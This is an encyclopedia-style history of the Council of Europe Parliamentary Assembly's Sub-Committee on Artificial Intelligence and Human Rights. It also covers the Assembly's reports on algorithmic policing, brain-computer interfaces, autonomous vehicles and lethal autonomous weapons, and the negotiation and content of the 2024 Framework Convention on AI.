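# The Sub-Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly

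## How the Sub-Committee was created and what it can do, 2017 to January 2019

The Sub-Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights is a group of national parliamentarians who follow artificial intelligence (AI) for the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation in Strasbourg. It belongs to the Committee on Legal Affairs and Human Rights (the Legal Affairs Committee) of the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, or PACE. The committee decided in December 2018 to create it, and its members first met on 22 January 2019. They question experts and promote the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, the Framework Convention of May 2024. Rapporteurs appointed by the full committees, not the sub-committee, draft the Assembly's positions on AI.

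### The Council of Europe and its Assembly

The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union, although they share a flag and the EU has a body called the European Council. Ten states founded the Council of Europe in 1949. It had 47 members when the Sub-Committee started work and has had 46 since it expelled Russia in 2022. Its members include Turkey, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, which are not in the EU. While the EU can pass laws that bind its member states, the Council of Europe works mostly through treaties, which bind only the states that ratify them. The best known is the European Convention on Human Rights, which people can enforce against a government at the European Court of Human Rights.

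Governments sit in the Committee of Ministers, the executive body, which adopts the treaties. National parliaments send some of their own members to the Assembly, which has no direct elections. It meets in Strasbourg four times a year, for about a week each time, and a smaller Standing Committee can act for it in between. The Assembly cannot legislate, but it may debate any question of common concern except national defence, and it elects the judges of the Court.

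Most members join a political group with members from different countries. The main groups here are the centre-right EPP/CD, the centre-left SOC, the liberal ALDE and the conservative ECPA, which was called the European Conservatives in 2019.

### From a motion to a resolution

Under PACE's *Rules of Procedure of the Assembly*, as amended up to 2025, a text normally passes through five stages.

1. Members table a motion of at most 300 words. Twenty of them, from at least five national delegations, must sign it. A committee can also table a motion of its own.
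2. The President of the Assembly checks that the motion is in order. The Bureau, the Assembly's steering body, then refers it to a committee for report, forwards it for information only, or drops it. The Assembly or its Standing Committee ratifies that choice. Only one committee can report on a motion, though the Bureau may ask others for an opinion. PACE took this route with a motion on the legal aspects of "autonomous" vehicles, which went to the Legal Affairs Committee for report. A reference lapses after two years.
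3. The committee appoints one of its members as rapporteur. It is supposed to look at competence and availability first, and after that at the balance between political groups, between the sexes and between countries.
4. The rapporteur prepares a draft text and an explanatory memorandum, which contains the evidence and the argument. The committee votes on the draft text alone and merely takes note of the memorandum.
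5. The Assembly, or the Standing Committee on its behalf, debates the draft, votes on amendments and adopts or rejects the result.

The adopted text can take one of three forms. In a resolution, the Assembly expresses its own decision or view. In a recommendation, it proposes measures to the Committee of Ministers that only governments can carry out. In an opinion, it answers a request, for example one from the Committee of Ministers about a draft treaty. "Opinion" also means one committee's comments on another committee's report. The commenting committee may propose amendments to the other's draft, as the Legal Affairs Committee did on AI in 2017.

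### Where a sub-committee comes in

A sub-committee has no formal part in any of the five stages. It exists to help the committee that appoints it.

A committee as large as the Legal Affairs Committee may have three standing sub-committees, or more if two-thirds of the Bureau agree. It decides each sub-committee's membership and remit when it appoints it. A sub-committee may have up to a third as many members as the committee has seats, plus the committee's chair, who is automatically a member. Nobody may sit on more than two sub-committees. The members elect a chair and a vice-chair, who can serve a second term. Otherwise, sub-committees follow committee procedure. They meet in private unless they decide to meet in public, and they may invite outsiders to speak. Hearings with outside speakers are the main activity a sub-committee can organise for itself.

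A sub-committee must inform its committee of its work, and the committee has to approve its decisions. A sub-committee cannot table motions, receive references from the Bureau or present reports to the Assembly, because those powers belong to committees. It therefore cannot adopt a resolution or recommendation, send a draft of one to the Assembly, or bind the Legal Affairs Committee or a government. Its members keep all their ordinary rights, so any of them may sign a motion or become a rapporteur, but a rapporteur works for the full committee.

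A sub-committee ceases to exist unless its committee re-appoints it during the first part-session of each year, in January.

The Assembly has since put the main restriction more bluntly. On 22 May 2026, the Standing Committee adopted a resolution, PACE's *Restructuring and streamlining of the Assembly's Rules of Procedure* (2026), with a new rulebook that takes effect at the opening of the January 2027 part-session. Its appendix includes the sentence "A committee cannot delegate decision making to sub-committee." The new rules drop the requirement that the committee approve a sub-committee's decisions, presumably because there will be no decisions of substance to approve. This is probably a clarification and not a loss of power, since the rapporteur, Efstathiou (2026), explained in *Restructuring and streamlining of the Rules of Procedure* that the rewrite would make no significant "material"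 changes.

The Assembly has amended its Rules several times since 2018, so that year's wording may have differed in places, but the practice in January 2019 fits the description. That month, the Legal Affairs Committee's Sub-Committee on Human Rights ranked candidates from seven countries for the Council of Europe's anti-torture committee. The full committee then approved the ranking and passed it to the Bureau.

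### The Assembly's AI work in 2017

The Assembly addressed AI before it had a sub-committee on the subject. On 28 April 2017 it adopted Recommendation 2102 (2017), *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights*. "Convergence" means the merging of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and the cognitive sciences. The Culture Committee led the work, which took nineteen months from the reference in September 2015 to the vote. The rapporteur was Jean-Yves Le Déaut, a French member of SOC. His report of the same title (Le Déaut, 2017) examined the social, ethical and legal consequences of technologies that blur the line between human and machine.

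Three days before the vote, the Legal Affairs Committee approved an opinion on *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights*. Its rapporteur, Boriss Cilevičs, a Latvian member of SOC, wrote of giving a legal view that "we lack the expertise to do so", because hardly any such expertise existed yet (Cilevičs, 2017). He defined "genuine" AI by its ability to produce results not directly foreseen in the programmer's instructions. Such a system gathers and processes new data and in some sense learns and decides on its own.

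That definition creates the legal difficulty, because if the programmer did not foresee the result, it is unclear who should answer for it. Cilevičs left the question of whether an AI system could hold rights of its own to science fiction, but he considered responsibility for damage caused by such a system, including human rights violations, to be already a practical matter.

The European Parliament, the EU's elected chamber, had just addressed the same point in a resolution on robotics. Parliament wanted legislation on liability, especially for self-driving cars, and asked the European Commission to consider a specific legal status for robots in the long run, to establish who is liable. Cilevičs argued instead that human beings are accountable whatever the circumstances, and that calling a machine's decisions "independent" cannot excuse its creators, owners and managers, even where no human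 commander or operator directly ordered the harmful act.

Cilevičs's rule excludes the defence that the machine made the decision. But he listed creators, owners and managers together without dividing responsibility among them, so a person injured by a system would still not know which of them to sue. He also treated human-rights violations and ordinary damage together, although the European Convention on Human Rights binds states and a claim against a car maker falls under national liability law. He acknowledged that the subject was too vast for his opinion, which was only a few pages long, and suggested a future report.

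The committee proposed four amendments to Le Déaut's draft. One would have written the rule on human accountability into the recommendation. Another recalled a principle from the Oviedo Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on biomedicine, that the human being has primacy over the sole interest of society or science. Cilevičs thought this principle especially relevant to care robots. He wrote that if robots replaced human contact altogether, Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, might be at stake. The committee also wanted governments to finish modernising the 1981 data-protection convention "without further delay".

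The last amendment concerned weapons. In 2015 the Assembly had called on states not to use automated procedures to select people for targeted killing based on communication patterns or other mass surveillance data. The committee wanted to repeat this call and extend it from drones to other combat equipment with AI, and to software that might harm people, property or privacy.

### October and December 2018

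The proposal for a sub-committee first appears in the records eighteen months later, in PACE's *Carnet de bord* (2018), the secretariat's synopsis of the Legal Affairs Committee's meeting on 11 October 2018. The committee devoted its regular debate on current human-rights issues to AI. Its guest was Jan Kleijssen, the Council of Europe's AI coordinator and its director for the information society and action against crime. The next item was a proposal to replace the Sub-Committee on Crime Problems and the Fight against Terrorism with a sub-committee on AI and human rights in 2019. The members discussed it and postponed the decision to their December meeting.

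The committee met in Paris on 13 December, with Thorhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic member of SOC, in the chair. It decided to create the new body in place of the old one (PACE, *Carnet de bord*, 2019). Members who wanted a sub-committee seat for 2019 would have to choose between the sub-committees on human rights, the implementation of the Court's judgments, and AI.

Neither synopsis gives a reason for the swap or names the person who proposed it. If the limit of three sub-committees already applied in 2018, it partly explains the change. PACE's *Work of the Committee on Legal Affairs and Human Rights (AS/Jur)*, an undated overview by the secretariat, lists three sub-committees before the swap, including the one on crime and terrorism. A fourth would have required the Bureau's permission, so the committee had to drop one to make room. Why it dropped that one is guesswork. The synopsis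 records meetings of the other two during the October week but none of the crime sub-committee, though its chair, the Ukrainian member Georgii Logvynskyi, got permission to attend a counter-terrorism conference in Odesa. A single week without a meeting is only weak evidence that the sub-committee had run out of work.

The case for a forum on AI is easier to reconstruct. Interest in AI was growing elsewhere in the Assembly. On 10 December, three days before the decision, the Social Affairs Committee tabled its own motion, *Artificial intelligence and labour markets* (PACE, 2018). The Legal Affairs Committee had also just heard Kleijssen when it first considered the proposal. But there is no written record that either of these events, or the 2017 opinion with its call for more work, led to the Sub-Committee. The October, December and January synopses contain no terms of reference for it beyond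 its name.

### The first meeting, 22 January 2019

The Legal Affairs Committee formally constituted its three sub-committees on 21 January 2019 and approved their membership the next morning, according to PACE's *Carnet de bord* (2019) on the January session. Logvynskyi took one of the AI Sub-Committee's 29 seats, four of which were still vacant.

It first met at three o'clock that afternoon. Lord Balfe, a British member of the European Conservatives, opened the meeting as the oldest member present. He was also the candidate for chair, so Ævarsdóttir presided over the election. The members chose Balfe as chair and Pieter Omtzigt, a Dutch member of EPP/CD, as vice-chair, both by acclamation. Omtzigt was then the committee's rapporteur on the murder of the Maltese journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia. The first meeting on AI was probably very short, because another of the committee's sub-committees,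 on which Omtzigt also sat, opened its meeting at ten past three.

The members planned to invite Kleijssen for an exchange of views, to learn where the Council of Europe's own work on AI stood. They also wanted Balfe and Omtzigt to attend a conference on AI, human rights and the rule of law in Helsinki on 26 and 27 February, which Finland was organising during its presidency of the Committee of Ministers. The trip needed the full committee's authorisation, so the Sub-Committee requested it, with Ævarsdóttir as a stand-in if either could not go. The committee agreed on 24 January, provided that invitations arrived and money was available.

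On 21 January, the day before the Sub-Committee met, the committee appointed Cilevičs rapporteur for its first report on AI, "Justice by algorithm", which dealt with AI in policing and criminal justice. His name is not on the Sub-Committee's first list of members.

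## The first reports and the call for a binding treaty, 2019 to 2021

### One hearing and one election

The Sub-Committee had meant to meet again in April 2019, but its next recorded meeting was a hearing in Paris on 29 May. The meeting was open to the public and to parliamentarians outside the Sub-Committee, according to PACE's *Carnet de bord de la réunion tenue à Strasbourg* (2019) for the April session. Balfe presided. Yannick Meneceur, the Council of Europe's policy adviser on AI, moderated. PACE's *Carnet de bord de la réunion tenue à Paris* (2019) lists four other speakers:

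- Claude Castelluccia, head of a research team at the French computer-science institute INRIA, gave a general introduction to AI.
- Giuseppe Contissa of the University of Bologna spoke about AI in legal systems.
- Karen Yeung of the University of Birmingham spoke by video about ethics and regulation.
- Corina Călugăru, Moldova's ambassador and the Committee of Ministers' coordinator for information policy, described the Council of Europe's current and future work on AI.

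Călugăru spoke on the subject the Sub-Committee had wanted Kleijssen to address in January. Yeung already worked with the Council of Europe, and *Étude sur les incidences des technologies numériques avancées* (Yeung, 2019), a study written for it, examined how AI affects the concept of responsibility. The synopsis gives the speakers' topics but not their arguments, so it doesn't show what the members learned.

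On 28 January 2020, the Sub-Committee elected a new chair by acclamation, Ziya Altunyaldız, a Turkish member without a political group, and put off choosing a vice-chair. The meeting began at ten past three and the next sub-committee's at twenty past, according to PACE's *Carnet de bord de la réunion tenue à Strasbourg* (2020). Altunyaldız had been a member from the start and was already writing one of the committee's AI reports, on autonomous vehicles. Balfe stayed on as an ordinary member, but Omtzigt is not on the new list of members.

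The next documented meeting is a ten-minute one in Paris on 23 May 2022, listed in the Assembly's online calendar as PACE's *Meeting of the sub-committee on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The Sub-Committee may have met in between, since few of the committee's synopses for the period have been found. Only three meetings are documented for 2019 to 2021, and members heard evidence at only one of them.

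### "Justice by algorithm", from motion to reply

The committee's report on AI in policing began with a motion that Cilevičs tabled on 26 September 2018, two weeks before the committee first discussed creating the Sub-Committee. Omtzigt and Ævarsdóttir were among the 23 others who signed it. The motion, PACE's *Justice by algorithm* (2018), accepted that prediction software had often proved effective but listed four concerns: companies keep their algorithms secret, biased data produce biased results, officials may hesitate to overrule the software, and a police force that loses control of its data to a supplier may have to keep paying that supplier whatever the price.

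The committee appointed Cilevičs in January 2019, considered his introductory note in April and agreed to hear up to three experts. It heard two at a meeting in Berlin, which Northumbria University dates to 15 November. They were Michael Veale, who taught digital rights at University College London, and Marion Oswald, a legal scholar at Northumbria who had studied police algorithms and took part by video. Cilevičs had to cancel a visit to West Midlands Police in England because of the pandemic, so he interviewed two of its officers and a member of its ethics committee by video.

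Cilevičs (2020), in *Justice by algorithm*, concentrated on three tools. One was PredPol, an American product that police use to predict where and when crimes will happen. It needs only the type, place and time of past crimes, and the company argued that the software could not violate anyone's rights because it used no personal data. Cilevičs disagreed. If officers have long patrolled one neighbourhood more than others, they will have recorded more of the crime there. The software then predicts more crime there, and the force sends more patrols, which record more crime. Where most residents belong to one ethnic or religious group, the result can be unlawful discrimination even though nobody entered ethnicity as a variable. Kent Police, which paid £100,000 a year for PredPol until 2018, found its predictions good but had trouble showing that they reduced crime.

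HART sorts suspects into low, medium and high risk of reoffending. Durham Police built it with Cambridge researchers from the records of 104,000 people arrested over five years. Suspects rated medium risk could join a four-month programme instead of facing prosecution. Durham chose a version that would wrongly rate more people as high risk so that it would miss fewer dangerous ones. People wrongly rated high risk lost their chance of the programme and could end up in pre-trial detention. The force stressed that officers made the final decision, but Cilevičs cited doubts about whether an officer short of time would overrule a tool built to catch what officers miss.

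American courts use the third tool, COMPAS, in decisions on bail, sentencing and parole. The news site ProPublica found that the tool made mistakes at about the same rate for black and white people, but was more likely to wrongly rate black people as high risk and white people as low risk. Critics disputed the statistics, and one argued that the bias was in the justice system, not the tool. Cilevičs replied that the harm to the individual is much the same either way. That is true, but the remedy depends on the source of the bias, because a supplier can repair a faulty tool but cannot correct decades of unequal arrests with new software.

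Cilevičs proposed regulation rather than an outright ban, but some of his sources drew stronger conclusions. American researchers wrote in 2019 that no technical fix would solve the problems of pre-trial risk scores, and recommended other reforms. The Pretrial Justice Institute, which had promoted such scores, gave them up in 2020. Detention rates had fallen, but about half of those detained were still black. Cilevičs's evidence was also a narrow base for advice to 47 countries. It came mostly from Britain and the United States, with one Dutch example, a system for finding unsolved cases worth reopening.

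His best evidence for regulation came from the West Midlands. The ethics committee there advised the police force and its elected commissioner on data projects. It had rejected several proposals and accepted another only in its third version. The police had always followed its advice, but they were free to ignore it, and a future commissioner could abolish the committee. The officers themselves pointed out that Britain had no specific law on police use of AI.

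The Standing Committee adopted the text on 22 October 2020 as Resolution 2342, PACE's *Justice by algorithm* (2020), with only small changes to the committee's wording. In it the Assembly made thirteen requests to member states. At least seven match points that Veale and Oswald had made in Berlin. They had wanted, among other things:

- a register of the AI systems that public bodies use, so that someone can see their combined effect;
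- enough expertise inside the police to judge a product and refuse it;
- a rule that police only use systems that can be tested where they operate;
- care when adding AI to older technology, as when facial recognition turns ordinary street cameras into mass surveillance.

This is unusually clear evidence that a hearing shaped an Assembly text, but the full committee, not the Sub-Committee, held it. Cilevičs did not mention the Sub-Committee in his account of the evidence. Contissa's talk in May 2019 covered a closely related subject, but there is no evidence that Cilevičs used it. He joined the Sub-Committee only in January 2020, when becoming chair of the Legal Affairs Committee automatically made him a member.

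The Assembly asked less of governments collectively. In Recommendation 2182, which has the same title, PACE (2020) asked the Committee of Ministers to bear in mind the particular dangers of AI in policing while it considered a legal framework. The ministers replied a year later, in the Council of Europe's *Justice by algorithm* (2021). They agreed about the dangers and named discrimination, privacy and fair trials as specific concerns, but they promised no rules on police use. They pointed to existing guidance and to their plan for a general treaty, which instruments for particular sectors might supplement. They had settled that plan in May 2021, five months before the reply, so the reply is poor evidence that the report changed their minds.

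### Brain-computer interfaces and autonomous vehicles

On 29 May 2019, a few hours before the Sub-Committee's hearing, the Legal Affairs Committee appointed rapporteurs for two more AI reports. It chose Olivier Becht, a French member of ALDE, for the report on brain-computer interfaces and Altunyaldız for the report on vehicles.

A brain-computer interface combines a device that records or stimulates brain activity with an algorithm that decodes the recording or composes the stimulation signal. A paralysed person can use one to move a robotic arm. Becht visited laboratories and companies in California in February 2020. The pandemic prevented a planned committee hearing, so three experts sent written contributions. In *The brain-computer interface*, Becht (2020) conceded that the technology was still limited. The best implants of the time monitored hundreds of neurons in one area of the brain,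 while a general-purpose interface would need to sample tens or hundreds of thousands of sites. He still wanted rules, because such a device may reach thoughts that a person cannot consciously hide or filter.

The committee's draft asked states to set ethical and legal limits on the technology, create bodies to oversee it, and consider four new "neurorights". Roughly, cognitive liberty is the freedom to use or refuse the technology, mental privacy is control over one's brain data, mental integrity is protection from harmful interference with the mind, and psychological continuity is protection of one's sense of identity. The draft also raised the possibility of adding these rights to the European Convention on Human Rights through a protocol. This was the most ambitious legal idea in the committee's three reports, because the Court could then rule on the new rights. The text became Resolution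 2344, PACE's *The brain-computer interface* (2020).

Balfe, then chair of the Sub-Committee, had signed Altunyaldız's motion, PACE's *Legal aspects of "autonomous" vehicles* (2019). The full committee heard this report's experts in Berlin too: an official from the German transport ministry, a Berlin AI professor and a lawyer from the Law Commission in London. Altunyaldız became chair of the Sub-Committee after the hearing.

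Altunyaldız (2020), in *Legal aspects of "autonomous" vehicles*, used the industry's scale from level 0, where a human does all the driving, to level 5, where the car never needs a human driver. He was mainly concerned with levels 3 and 4. At level 3 the car drives itself some of the time, but the person inside must stay alert and take over when the system cannot handle the situation. If such a car kills a pedestrian while the system is properly in control, there may be nobody to punish under criminal law, which deals with human conduct. The person inside was not driving, and the manufacturer may have followed every regulation.

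Altunyaldız's draft allowed exceptions to the rule of human accountability that Cilevičs had proposed in 2017. According to the draft, states might need new ways to divide criminal liability, or alternatives to it where "no human can reasonably be held responsible". For damages, the draft suggested strict liability, under which victims receive compensation without proving that anyone was at fault. This is more practical than the 2017 rule because it separates punishment from compensation. But the draft did not specify whether the owner, manufacturer or insurer should pay.

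The draft also dealt with the choices a car must make when it cannot avoid a collision. Buyers may prefer a car that protects them first, so competition could push manufacturers away from what is best for everyone on the road. Altunyaldız thought governments might have to standardise these choices. The committee asked states to apply human-rights standards when they regulate these vehicles, and asked the United Nations working party on vehicle automation to assess the human-rights impact of its future rules. The Standing Committee adopted the text as Resolution 2346, PACE's *Legal aspects of “autonomous” vehicles* (2020).

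### The October 2020 texts and their five principles

The three legal reports were part of a set of seven. An overview of AI work by the Council of Europe lists seven recommendations and six resolutions, because the Assembly adopted a recommendation on health care but no resolution. Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe calls for international convention* counted five reports, leaving out those on discrimination and brain-computer interfaces.

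| Subject and texts | Committee and rapporteur | Rapporteur's seat on the Sub-Committee | Sub-Committee evidence on the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic governance of AI (Resolution 2341, Recommendation 2181) | Political Affairs: Deborah Bergamini, Italy, EPP/CD | None recorded | Yeung's talk on regulation, May 2019; no recorded use |
| Policing and criminal justice (2342, 2182) | Legal Affairs: Boriss Cilevičs, Latvia, SOC | Automatic member from January 2020 | Contissa's talk on legal systems, May 2019; no recorded use |
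| Discrimination (2343, 2183) | Equality: Christophe Lacroix, Belgium, SOC | Member in 2019, not on the 2020 list | None recorded |
| Brain-computer interfaces (2344, 2184) | Legal Affairs: Olivier Becht, France, ALDE | Alternate in 2019 and 2020 | None recorded |
| Labour markets (2345, 2186) | Social Affairs: Stefan Schennach, Austria, SOC | None recorded | None recorded |
| Autonomous vehicles (2346, 2187) | Legal Affairs: Ziya Altunyaldız, Turkey, no group | Member in 2019, chair from January 2020 | None recorded |
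| Health care (Recommendation 2185) | Social Affairs: Selin Sayek Böke, Turkey, SOC | None recorded | None recorded |

The information on who held seats in 2019 comes from the January list in PACE's *Carnet de bord de la réunion tenue à Strasbourg* (2019). Four of the seven rapporteurs sat on the Sub-Committee at some point, if Becht, an alternate, is counted. This overlap is only a weak link between the Sub-Committee and the rapporteurs' reports, because the Legal Affairs Committee shared many members with its sub-committees, and a rapporteur would have heard the same colleagues in the full committee.

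The Assembly based its approach on five ethical principles. Cilevičs took them from research comparing the many existing codes of AI ethics, so the Assembly was endorsing a consensus.

- **Transparency:** people can find out how a system works and how it reached its result.
- **Justice and fairness:** the system does not discriminate, and those it affects can challenge the result and obtain a remedy.
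- **Human responsibility:** a human being answers for any decision that affects someone's rights.
- **Safety and security:** the system resists interference and does not do things its makers never intended.
- **Privacy:** the system complies with data-protection law.

The principles are easy to agree on because they leave hard choices open, such as how many people Durham Police may wrongly rate as high risk in order to catch one more dangerous offender. Becht's report added seven principles for neurotechnology, several of which overlap with these.

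### Why the Assembly wanted binding law

Resolution 2342 left open the possibility that ethical principles would be voluntary, but Bergamini's report did not. In Resolution 2341, PACE's *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence* (2020), the Assembly found that non-binding rules and self-regulation had "proven so far not sufficient", a finding quoted in the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *COE Parliamentarians Call for Democratic Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The companion recommendation called for a treaty. Justicia's *Establishing a ‘legally binding instrument’ for democratic governance of AI* gives its main aims as limiting the misuse of AI against democracy, for instance to manipulate public opinion, and making governments more accountable. PACE's *La nécessité d’une gouvernance démocratique de l’intelligence artificielle* (2019) records that Bergamini's committee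 had gathered its evidence in October 2019.

Cilevičs gave much of the reasoning in his memorandum. Opponents of regulation said that it would stifle innovation, that it was too early, or that the nature of AI made it impossible. He replied that governments had left internet companies largely alone in the 1990s, and he quoted the law professor Paul Nemitz, who blamed that choice for mass surveillance, online incitement and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy exploited Facebook users' data. He also saw less reason to wait with AI than with the early internet, because some of the world's most powerful companies had controlled AI from the outset. The analogy shows that waiting can do harm, but it doesn't show which rules would have helped.

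His other argument was that if each country sets its own standards, companies can move to wherever the standards are lowest, which he called "ethics shopping". This is a reason for common rules among the countries where developers are based. It is a weaker argument for common rules on police use, because a police force cannot relocate. A European treaty also would not stop a company from moving outside Europe.

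Governments had already begun to consider a legal framework for AI when the Assembly pressed for one. In May 2019, twelve days before the Sub-Committee's hearing, the Committee of Ministers ordered a study of whether such a framework was feasible. That September it set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to carry out the study. Government representatives sat on CAHAI, and companies, campaign groups, researchers and the Assembly also took part. According to the Council of Europe's *Abridged meeting report and list of decisions* (2021), Gregor Strojin of Slovenia chaired the committee.

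CAHAI completed its feasibility study in December 2020, two months after the Assembly's vote. Cilevičs had hoped the Assembly's texts would guide it, and the timing allowed for that. In their reply to Bergamini's recommendation, the Council of Europe's *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence* (2021), the ministers quoted their May 2021 decision to give priority to a framework that could include a binding treaty, but did not credit the Assembly with it. The decision also set May 2022 as the target for starting negotiations, and CAHAI spent the rest of 2021 drafting a list of what such a treaty might contain.

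## The AI treaty and the report on autonomous weapons, 2022 to September 2024

### The chairs from 2022 to 2024

Ævarsdóttir, who had presided over the Sub-Committee's first election in 2019, chaired it herself in 2022 and 2023, according to a remark she made in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024). The record of a January 2022 election is missing, and PACE's January 2023 synopsis lists the Sub-Committee's members but no election or chair. The only subject Ævarsdóttir mentions from her time as chair is social media bots, which the members discussed as a danger to elections and public debate.

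Damien Cottier, a Swiss member of ALDE, became chair of the Sub-Committee on 25 January 2024. He had chaired the full Legal Affairs Committee from 23 January 2023 until 23 January 2024, when it chose Lord Keen, a British member of the conservative group, to succeed him. The Sub-Committee met on the morning of 24 January but postponed its own election, then elected Cottier by acclamation the next day, according to PACE's *Synopsis of the meeting held in Strasbourg* (2024). It again left the post of vice-chair vacant.

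Cottier took over a sub-committee that had trouble filling its seats. It had 25 members for 29 seats in January 2019, 16 for 29 in January 2023 and 17 for 28 in January 2024. The committee's other two sub-committees also had 28 seats each in January 2024, with 23 and 26 members. Ævarsdóttir was no longer on the AI sub-committee's list.

### Cottier's report on autonomous weapons

Four days after the committee elected Cottier as its chair, the Assembly debated his report on weapons that choose their own targets. It adopted the text on 27 January 2023 as Resolution 2485, *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)*. Cottier was a member of the Sub-Committee at the time, but the report came from the full committee, and there is no record of a Sub-Committee hearing on weapons.

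The resolution uses the International Committee of the Red Cross's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without human intervention. This excludes drones that a pilot controls throughout and automatic systems whose programming makes their actions totally predictable.

The Assembly tested such weapons against three rules of humanitarian law, the law that governs armed conflict:

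- **Distinction:** an attacker must tell military targets from civilian ones. The Assembly thought a well-designed weapon could do this.
- **Proportionality:** an attacker must weigh the likely civilian casualties against the military advantage. The Assembly considered this a judgement about values, which only a human can make, so some human control is indispensable.
- **Precaution:** users must be able to adjust or cancel a weapon's effects, so they must be able to reasonably foresee how it will react.

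The rule on precaution is hard to reconcile with the definition of an autonomous weapon, which excludes weapons whose behaviour is totally predictable. A weapon could still satisfy both if its behaviour were predictable enough, but the resolution doesn't set a threshold for how predictable it must be.

The Assembly based its human-rights argument on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires the law to protect the right to life. A state that wants to use autonomous weapons therefore needs legislation defining the limited circumstances in which it may do so. The Court's judgments concern other weapons, but the Assembly wanted standards at least as strict for autonomous ones.

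The Assembly asked for human control at every stage of a weapon's life. Designers must build the weapon so that it can operate lawfully, and a commander who activates it must understand both the weapon and the surroundings, especially the danger to civilians. Once the weapon is selecting and attacking targets, however, the Assembly said only that further human intervention "may be necessary". The resolution refers to "significant" control, "effective" control and "appropriate levels of human judgment" without choosing between them. A weapon could thus select its own target lawfully if people had done enough beforehand. A coalition of 54 non-governmental organisations wanted a preventive ban on the research, development and use of such weapons, a position the European Parliament had taken in 2018.

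The Assembly instead backed a proposal by a group of European states in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Weapons that operate entirely outside human control and a responsible chain of command would be unlawful. States would regulate other weapons with autonomous features, and could never transfer responsibility to the machine. If a weapon malfunctioned, any resulting unlawful act should be traceable to the people who designed, made, programmed or deployed the weapon and, ultimately, to the state that used it. This improves on the rule of human accountability that Cilevičs proposed in 2017, which did not specify who must answer when the others cannot.

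The Assembly wanted a binding protocol or a separate convention, with a code of conduct in the meantime. If the talks failed, it wanted member states to consider starting the work at the Council of Europe. That would be awkward, because the organisation's Statute excludes national defence. Ævarsdóttir later gave the best answer, that military operations can still violate human-rights treaties, including the European Convention. The governments then negotiating the AI treaty did not follow that reasoning.

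### The negotiations

The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), which succeeded CAHAI, negotiated the Framework Convention at ten meetings between April 2022 and March 2024. The 46 member states took part, as did the European Union and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers.

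Neither observers nor Ævarsdóttir, who represented the Assembly, could attend the sessions where governments drafted the treaty. In January 2023, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) and three other groups protested against their exclusion, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). Ævarsdóttir submitted written comments and spoke at plenary meetings, but the drafting group settled the final compromises at the last moment, leaving the plenary no time to analyse them.

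On 23 January 2024, the full Legal Affairs Committee questioned the CAI's chair, Thomas Schneider, about the negotiations. The Sub-Committee did not have a chair for the year until two days later.

### What the treaty requires

The Council of Europe (2024) adopted the Framework Convention at a meeting of the Committee of Ministers on 17 May 2024. The treaty binds states, not companies. Each state that joins must make sure that activities involving AI systems, from design to retirement, are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In particular, it must:

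- put into practice general principles, including human dignity, transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability;
- make sure that people whose rights an AI system significantly affects can get enough information to contest a decision, and can complain to an authority;
- identify, assess and reduce risks, and consider whether some uses call for a ban or moratorium;
- set up or designate an independent body to check compliance;
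- report to the Conference of the Parties, the meeting of all the states that have joined, within two years and then periodically.

These duties leave governments a lot of room. Most articles require a state to "adopt or maintain" measures, so it may rely on existing laws. In the explanatory report, which is guidance and not an authoritative interpretation, the Council of Europe (2024) stated that the treaty creates no new human rights. States settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and the Conference can only make recommendations. Unlike the European Convention on Human Rights, the treaty does not let individuals take a government to an international court.

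The Council of Europe (2024) opened the treaty for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The treaty enters into force once five signatories, including at least three Council member states, have ratified it and a further three months have passed, on the first day of the following month. If the fifth ratification met these conditions on 10 January, for example, the treaty would enter into force on 1 May.

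Some activities fall partly or wholly outside the treaty. A state need not apply it to AI that protects its national security interests, whether a public body or a company does the work, on the understanding that the work complies with international law. Ordinary policing is covered unless national security is at stake, but Ævarsdóttir pointed to recent spyware cases in which the two were hard to separate. Research on systems not yet available for use is exempt unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty excludes national defence altogether, in wording the drafters took from the Statute, so it does not cover military use of the weapons in Cottier's report.

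### The dispute over private companies

The treaty's rules are stricter for public bodies than for private companies. A state must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a firm that assesses benefit claims for a ministry. If the same firm sells recruitment software to a private employer, the state only has to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It must declare whether it will do this by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies in full or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it can change its declaration at any time. According to the explanatory report, these other measures may be administrative or voluntary and need not include new legislation.

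Governments defended this flexibility by pointing to the differences between legal systems around the world. The explanatory report adds that AI has an extremely wide range of uses in both the public and private sectors, and that the drafters expect states which do not apply the full rules to companies to develop their approach over time. Ævarsdóttir states more bluntly that some of the negotiating states would not accept the same rules for companies as for public bodies. In legal scholarship, Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* also attributes the treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated the treaty.

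One option in the draft of December 2023 covered the public and private sectors equally, and Ævarsdóttir supported it. Before the final plenary, negotiators also considered letting states exclude private companies under strict conditions. She could have accepted that, because the treaty would have covered companies unless a government formally excluded them. The adopted text does not cover companies by default.

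Civil society groups and academics called the treaty's weaker treatment of companies a "blank check". The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions saw it as an important gap in protection, since private firms develop and use many AI systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, warned that the treaty's provisions were so general that states would apply them differently. In a letter to Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, campaigners argued that a country with a legal difficulty should seek an exception for itself instead of asking everyone else to give up safeguards.

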